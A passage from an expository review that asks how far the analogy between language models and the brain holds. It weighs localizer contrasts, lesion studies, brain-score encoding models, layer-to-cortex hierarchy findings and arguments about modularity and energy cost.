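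It is also uncertain how good a proxy smoothness is for wiring. *Weight-similarity Topographic Networks Improve Retinotopy and Noise Robustness* argues that rewarding similar activity has no biological basis, and that this similarity should arise from a more realistic constraint. It instead rewards neighbouring units for having similar incoming weights, and tests this on handwritten digits. Topoformer and the grid-cell model of Khona and colleagues come closer to an explanation in this respect, because their smooth maps and modules result from local connections.

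Topo-Omni uses one matrix to map each layer onto the sheet and a second to reverse the mapping before the next layer. The first matrix could therefore produce much of the clustering by itself, in which case the connections inside the transformer would be no shorter than before. To test whether the smoother layout saves any wiring, one could multiply each connection's strength by its length on the sheet, add up the results, and compare the total with the control's.

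## How far the analogy with the brain holds

Several of the studies described so far draw a parallel between language models and the brain. Put together, their case runs as follows:

1. Contrasts that find selective areas in the brain also find selective units in language models.
2. Damage to those areas or units impairs the matching ability.
3. Tasks that rely on the same brain network share units in models, while tasks that rely on different brain networks mostly use different units.
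4. Models are therefore organised like brains.

AlKhamissi and colleagues rely mainly on contrasts and damage, while Han and colleagues rely mainly on shared units and damage. This is an argument from analogy, so true premises make the conclusion more likely but not certain. How much more likely depends on what "organised like brains" means.

### An area, a network or a division of labour

The strongest form of the analogy is that a model contains a counterpart to a brain area, such as the fusiform face area. Findings about contrasts, damage or overlap cannot establish this for an ordinary transformer, because a brain area is a continuous patch of cortex and the units in a transformer layer have no neighbours. Topo-Omni does have patches, but its training rewarded them.

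Claiming that a model has a counterpart to a brain network is more modest, because the areas in a brain network can be far apart. Even so, one set of units should respond across the whole range of a function's tasks, the function should fail without them, and other functions should survive their loss. The units should also be active together, but neither AlKhamissi's group nor Han's tested whether the activity of the units they selected rises and falls together on ordinary text.

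The weakest version of the analogy is that models and brains have a similar division of labour, with different kinds of task relying on different units. This similarity doesn't imply that each specialised part of a model has a counterpart in the brain. Even if models divide their work along the same lines as brains, there might be no set of units that works the way a brain network does.

### What a shared contrast can find

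A localizer always returns its top 1% of units, so finding some units with a contrast borrowed from neuroscience is no evidence for a parallel with the brain. Those units' responses to material not used to select them are more informative. AlKhamissi and colleagues used four kinds of text from brain-imaging research: sentences, unconnected words, sentences with made-up content words, and lists of non-words. The human language network responds most to sentences and least to non-words, with the other two in between. The models' language units had a similar profile on average, and random units did not. The language units also responded more to sentences than to equations, C++ code or random characters.

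The units were chosen because they responded more strongly to sentences than to non-words, so that difference was expected. The mixed conditions and the code are better tests of the analogy with the brain. But the parallel does not hold in every model. The language units in TopoLM and its control responded no more to sentences than to unconnected words.

How researchers select neurons can also affect which parallel they find. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) re-examined four reported parallels in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. One concerned number neurons, which in animals often respond most to a preferred number and less to numbers on either side. When they ranked MLP neurons by linear correlation with number, they found only neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily. The ranking explains this, because a neuron that peaks at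 5 and falls off equally on both sides has a correlation of exactly zero over the numbers 1 to 9. With a method that allowed for curved responses, they found peaked neurons in every model, though few or none among the top 30 in the Qwen models.

They also used d′ to measure how well single neurons picked out a concept such as Paris. In one representative model, d′ was about 6 on the data used to choose the neurons but only about 2 on new data, and for several concepts it fell below the level for made-up concepts. Using the selection data alone would have overstated d′ about threefold and made the parallel with the brain look stronger than it was.

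Tsvilodub and colleagues found that contrasts using different sets of social stories can select different units for reasoning about other minds, so it is unclear which units would correspond to the brain's theory-of-mind network.

### Aphasia and damaged models

People with global aphasia can still reason, as Mahowald and colleagues describe. If a model had a counterpart to the brain's language network, its reasoning should also survive the loss of its language units. The two main studies seem to disagree about whether it does. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without its language units cannot perform any task posed in words, while Han and colleagues found that switching off language neurons lowered performance in other domains by less than half a percentage point.

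AlKhamissi's group did not test this on sums or social reasoning, and the damage in the two studies was very different:

| | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Residual-stream coordinates | MLP neurons |
| Selected by | Sentences against non-words | Effect on the answer to one language task |
| Share removed | Up to 1% | 0.1% |
| Replacement value | Zero | Value on the alternative problem |

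The effect of switching off a unit probably depends a lot on its type. Every attention and MLP step can write to a given coordinate of the residual stream, so setting that coordinate to zero may erase information about numbers or people along with information about grammar. Switching off an MLP neuron removes only what that neuron adds to the residual stream.

The replacement value matters because a value from the alternative problem changes only what differs between the two versions. Suppose a neuron helps the model recognise that "86 + 15 =" is a sum. It will have nearly the same value on "86 + 16 =", so swapping the values changes almost nothing, even if the model could not do arithmetic without that neuron. The swap therefore tests whether language neurons carry the difference between 15 and 16, which nobody would expect, rather than whether the model can reason without reading the problem.

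Setting neurons to zero avoids this difficulty, and Han's group also tried this in Qwen2.5-32B. Zeroing language neurons lowered scores in other domains by only 0.7 points, so the replacement value alone cannot explain the disagreement. But it also lowered scores on other language tasks by only 8.5 points, whereas AlKhamissi's group removed 1% of units and saw an average loss of 28.5 points on its own language tests. A model that has lost 8.5 points resembles a person who has mild difficulty with word endings more than one with global aphasia, and it is less surprising that a person with the milder problem can still add.

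How well other abilities are spared also depends on how many neurons are replaced. When Han's group replaced the top 5%, the loss in other domains rose steeply, though that loss is an average over all four domains and so does not show how much of the rise came from language neurons.

To settle the matter, one could remove each kind of language unit in turn from the same model, adjust how many units are removed until each removal lowers the score on the same grammar test by, say, 20 points, and then compare how much each lowers the score on arithmetic. The sums should be in digits, because people with aphasia can often show what they know without words. Han's tasks already include arithmetic in both digits and words. AlKhamissi's group suggests using models that also accept images or sound, which could receive a problem without any text.

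Outside language, the premise about damage has less support. Jamaa and colleagues found that damaging units selected with hard sums or false-belief stories had no more effect than damaging random units. They suggest that the localizers may need broader material, such as multiplication and logic puzzles, and that researchers should also look at activity inside each layer, not just at its output. Both suggestions are reasonable and could explain why the parallel with the brain is missing here, but they aren't yet evidence that it exists.

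### Predicting brain activity

Another way to compare models with brains is to predict one from the other. An encoding model takes the activity x₁, x₂, … of a model's units on a sentence and predicts the response of a voxel or brain region as a weighted sum:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Researchers fit the weights on some sentences and test them on others. The correlation between predicted and measured responses is often called a brain score.

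AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the brain scores of language-selective and random units in 10 models. They used two datasets, one from 15 people who read short passages and one from 5 people who read 1,000 separate sentences. The table gives the p-values for the difference between the two sets of units. Its second column shows how many units each share represents in a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units.

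| Share of units | Number of units | p, passages | p, separate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125% | 40 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.0625% | 81 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| 0.125% | 163 | 0.138 | < 0.001 |
| 0.25% | 327 | 0.548 | 0.013 |
| 0.5% | 655 | 0.195 | 0.169 |
| 1% | 1,310 | 0.084 | 0.458 |

Language-selective units had a clear advantage only in small numbers. With 0.5% of units or more, the difference was not significant in either dataset, although a comparison of ten models could miss a small difference.

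Random units would be expected to catch up if many units carry a weak version of the same signal. Suppose each unit's activity is the signal, with a standard deviation of 1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. The average of n such units correlates with the signal at

r = 1 / √(1 + σ²/n)

If σ is 2 for selective units and 6 for random ones, ten selective units reach 0.85 and ten random units reach 0.47. With 1,000 of each, the figures are 0.998 and 0.98. Each selective unit is much more informative than a random one, but almost any large group of units carries the information.

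*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern without any brain data. Classifiers could tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using very small random sets of neurons, and selected neurons had the largest advantage when the sets were smallest. The language units may be the clearest carriers of a signal that is spread through much of the model, which fits a loose division of labour better than a self-contained network. The random units came from the whole model, so some of the selective units' advantage may come from the layers they are in.

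More generally, *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that no criterion yet shows whether a high brain score reflects a real match of mechanisms or a superficial correlation. One reply is that brain scores support testable predictions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment that used a GPT-based encoding model to select sentences to drive or suppress the human language network, and the sentences had the intended effect in new participants. But the effect depended mainly on how surprising and well-formed the sentences were, and two systems could both track these properties through quite different mechanisms.

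### Depth and the cortical hierarchy

If a model's layers corresponded to stages of processing in the cortex, early layers should best predict activity in areas that handle sound, and later layers should best predict activity in areas that combine meaning over longer stretches. Several earlier studies reported a similar pattern. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for it in brain recordings from 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French (*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*). They divided the brain into 416 regions and predicted activity in each region from every layer of a 12-layer multilingual version of BERT, an older type of transformer that reads text in both directions.

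The model predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages, but most pairs of layers differed significantly in only a few regions. The best layer for each region did not form a consistent progression either. Early layers did best in part of the temporal lobe for Mandarin, in frontal regions for English and at the back of the brain for French. The layers were not near copies of one another, since their activity grew less similar the further apart they were. GPT-2 gave much the same result in English. Mistral-7B had larger differences between layers in some places, but no simple progression.

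One reason may be that much of the prediction comes from the meanings of individual words, which persist across a model's layers. FastText, which gives a word the same vector wherever it appears, predicted the recordings at least as well as multilingual BERT. Context still added something, since in English, BERT's last layer explained variation in 46 of the 416 regions that its input vectors did not. The input vectors explained nothing beyond the last layer in any region.

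Some features of the study make a hierarchy harder to find. The model received only the current sentence as context, about 15 words on average, which limits what deep layers can contribute. The average correlation was below 0.04 even in the best-predicted large-scale brain network, so differences between layers would be small. Brain scans are also slow, and Yang and colleagues note that studies with faster recordings have found hierarchical effects. They reject only a simple one-to-one match between layers and stages of the cortex. For now, finding a unit halfway through a model gives little reason to place its counterpart halfway up the cortical hierarchy.

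### Damaging a model and predicting the brain

If particular parts of a model match the brain's language system, removing them should make the model worse at predicting brain activity. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, using recordings from the same collection and removing weights rather than units.

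1. Train a copy of each of six models further on novels in English, another on novels in Chinese and a third on novels in French.
2. Score every weight for each language by multiplying its size by the total size of its gradients during this training.
3. Add up the three scores, and set the top 1% of weights in each part of every layer to zero. This removes the "core" that matters for all three languages.
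4. In separate copies, remove the 1% of weights that rank much higher for one language than for the other two.
5. Use the activity of the final layer to predict the brain recordings, before and after each removal.

Removing the core reduced the average correlation with brain activity by 60.32%, with the largest losses in the temporal and frontal regions that respond to language. As a control, Cui and colleagues removed random weights and charted the resulting brain scores beside those of the intact and core-damaged models. They cite this as evidence that removing weights does not by itself explain the loss, but they give no number for the random condition in the text.

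The core removal also destroyed the model's ability to use language. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing evenly among the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the damaged model did much worse than chance. Random damage of the same size is an inadequate control if the model can still process language afterwards. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose smaller lesions, along with controls that remove other weights to lower language performance equally. The regional pattern does not solve the problem, because prediction accuracy can fall furthest in the regions that a working language model predicts best.

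Lesions targeting a single language left the models largely working. In Mistral-8B, each lesion worsened predictions of brain responses most for people listening to the matching language. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence for language-specific parts within a shared system. A simpler explanation is that the model had to read English text to predict the responses of people listening to English, so damage that makes it worse at reading English will also worsen those predictions, even if English speakers' brains have no special mechanism for English.

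### Tasks that share a brain network

The claim that models group tasks as brains do rests mostly on 46 tasks that Han and colleagues chose to represent four brain networks. One objection is that this choice built the four groups in from the start. Han and colleagues reply that clustering the tasks by shared neurons largely recovered the four groups, and did so better than clustering them by wording or meaning.

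This answers part of the objection, because the clustering could have mixed physical with social reasoning and mostly did not. But it could only group the tasks it received. If someone collects paint samples that are all close to red, yellow, green or blue, an algorithm will find four groups, although colour is continuous. A fairer sample would include tasks between the domains, such as judging whether a person could have seen an object behind a wall, which requires reasoning about both physics and what another person perceives. The modules that Yu and colleagues obtained from more varied texts, such as role-playing and translation, do not correspond neatly to the four brain networks.

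Computer code is a more demanding test of the analogy because it looks like language but, in people, mainly engages the multiple-demand network, which arithmetic also engages. In the models, code shared many neurons with arithmetic. This supports the analogy, but several of the code tasks require a calculation, so some sharing was likely regardless of how the brain handles code.

A true counterpart of the brain's multiple-demand network should matter for demanding problems of every kind, but the neurons Han's group found seem to be specialised for formal problems. This is also evidence against a close match. However, the group did not vary difficulty within each domain, so its results cannot rule out a set of neurons that matters for all demanding problems.

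The parallel for language has a similar weakness. Neither the circuit evidence reviewed in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* nor the grammar units of Kryvosheieva and colleagues point to a single language network in models, whereas the human language network responds to both word meanings and sentence structure.

Another approach is to change what a model concentrates on and see which brain regions it predicts best. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, used prompts or further training to make six "experts" from each of three models, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, social and abstract content and one for reasoning. For each type of content, they took a set of brain regions from a database of published studies. The regions in a set need not be adjacent, so the study compares the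 models with brain networks rather than single areas. They ranked the six experts by how well each predicted activity in the matching regions relative to the rest of the brain.

Sourati and colleagues subtract an expert's average rank from 3.5, the average expected from random matching, so a positive score means that experts tend to do best in their own regions. The score was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significant in 12. Experts in irrelevant subjects, such as restoring typewriters, did not produce a comparable effect. But the average advantage was modest, at 0.55 of a rank, compared with 0.31 for experts with shuffled labels after the same search for the best settings.

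These results suggest that models trained on text contain information relevant to several brain networks. They do not show that separate units hold this information, because each prompt or round of training can change activity throughout the model. A prompt about social content may simply strengthen the model's response to the people in a story, and the brain's social regions also respond to people.

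### Convergence and the cost of energy

Han and colleagues argue that if brains and language models arrived at a modular organisation separately, modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems. Similarly, bats and birds evolved wings separately, which suggests that wings are a good solution for flight. Han and colleagues add that modularity cannot depend on saving energy. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and giving each kind of task its own neurons is one way to keep most neurons inactive. But specialisation also appears in language models, where nothing in the training objective penalises active neurons.

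If a trait appears without a supposed cause, that cause is not necessary for it. The argument about energy relies on this reasoning, which holds only if the trait is the same in both cases. Han's group showed that the most influential neurons differ between tasks, whereas pressure to save energy would favour having few neurons active at once. These are different properties, because a model could have most of its neurons active during every task while a different 0.1% of them had the most influence on each answer. The models therefore show that different tasks can come to depend on different neurons without pressure to save energy, but not that sparse activity can arise this way. Energy may also have shaped the brain even if it isn't necessary for specialisation in general, a possibility Han's group leaves open.

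The general principle is harder to defend, because bats evolved flight independently of birds, while language models learn from text written by people, whose brains already separate language, calculation and social thought. Different kinds of text also cover different subjects, with arithmetic in textbooks and motives in novels, so a model might learn the division from its training text. Han's group can cite GPT-2, which also learned from human text but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. This shows that human text is not enough by itself, but text could still be the source of the division, since GPT-2 may be too small to learn either the abilities or the division between them.

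The strength of the analogy depends largely on whether language models develop specialised neurons because they must do several computations at once or because their training text is already divided into genres. Han's group suggests the first explanation. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require grammar, logic, physics and a grasp of motives all at once, and separate neurons would stop these computations from interfering with one another. They would also let the model learn about one subject without overwriting what it has learned about another. One could test this by training two models on the same sums and stories, keeping the sums separate from the stories for one model and putting them inside the stories for the other. The division between neurons should be weaker in the second model if genres cause it, and stronger if the need to compute several things at once does.

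There are also few independent cases. The six models are all transformers trained largely on internet text, so they count for much less than six. The image network that divided into face and object parts is more independent because it learned from photographs, although people chose the categories. Johnston and Fusi found that specialised groups emerged in their networks only for certain tasks and inputs, which suggests that specialisation depends on the structure of the problem rather than on intelligence as such.
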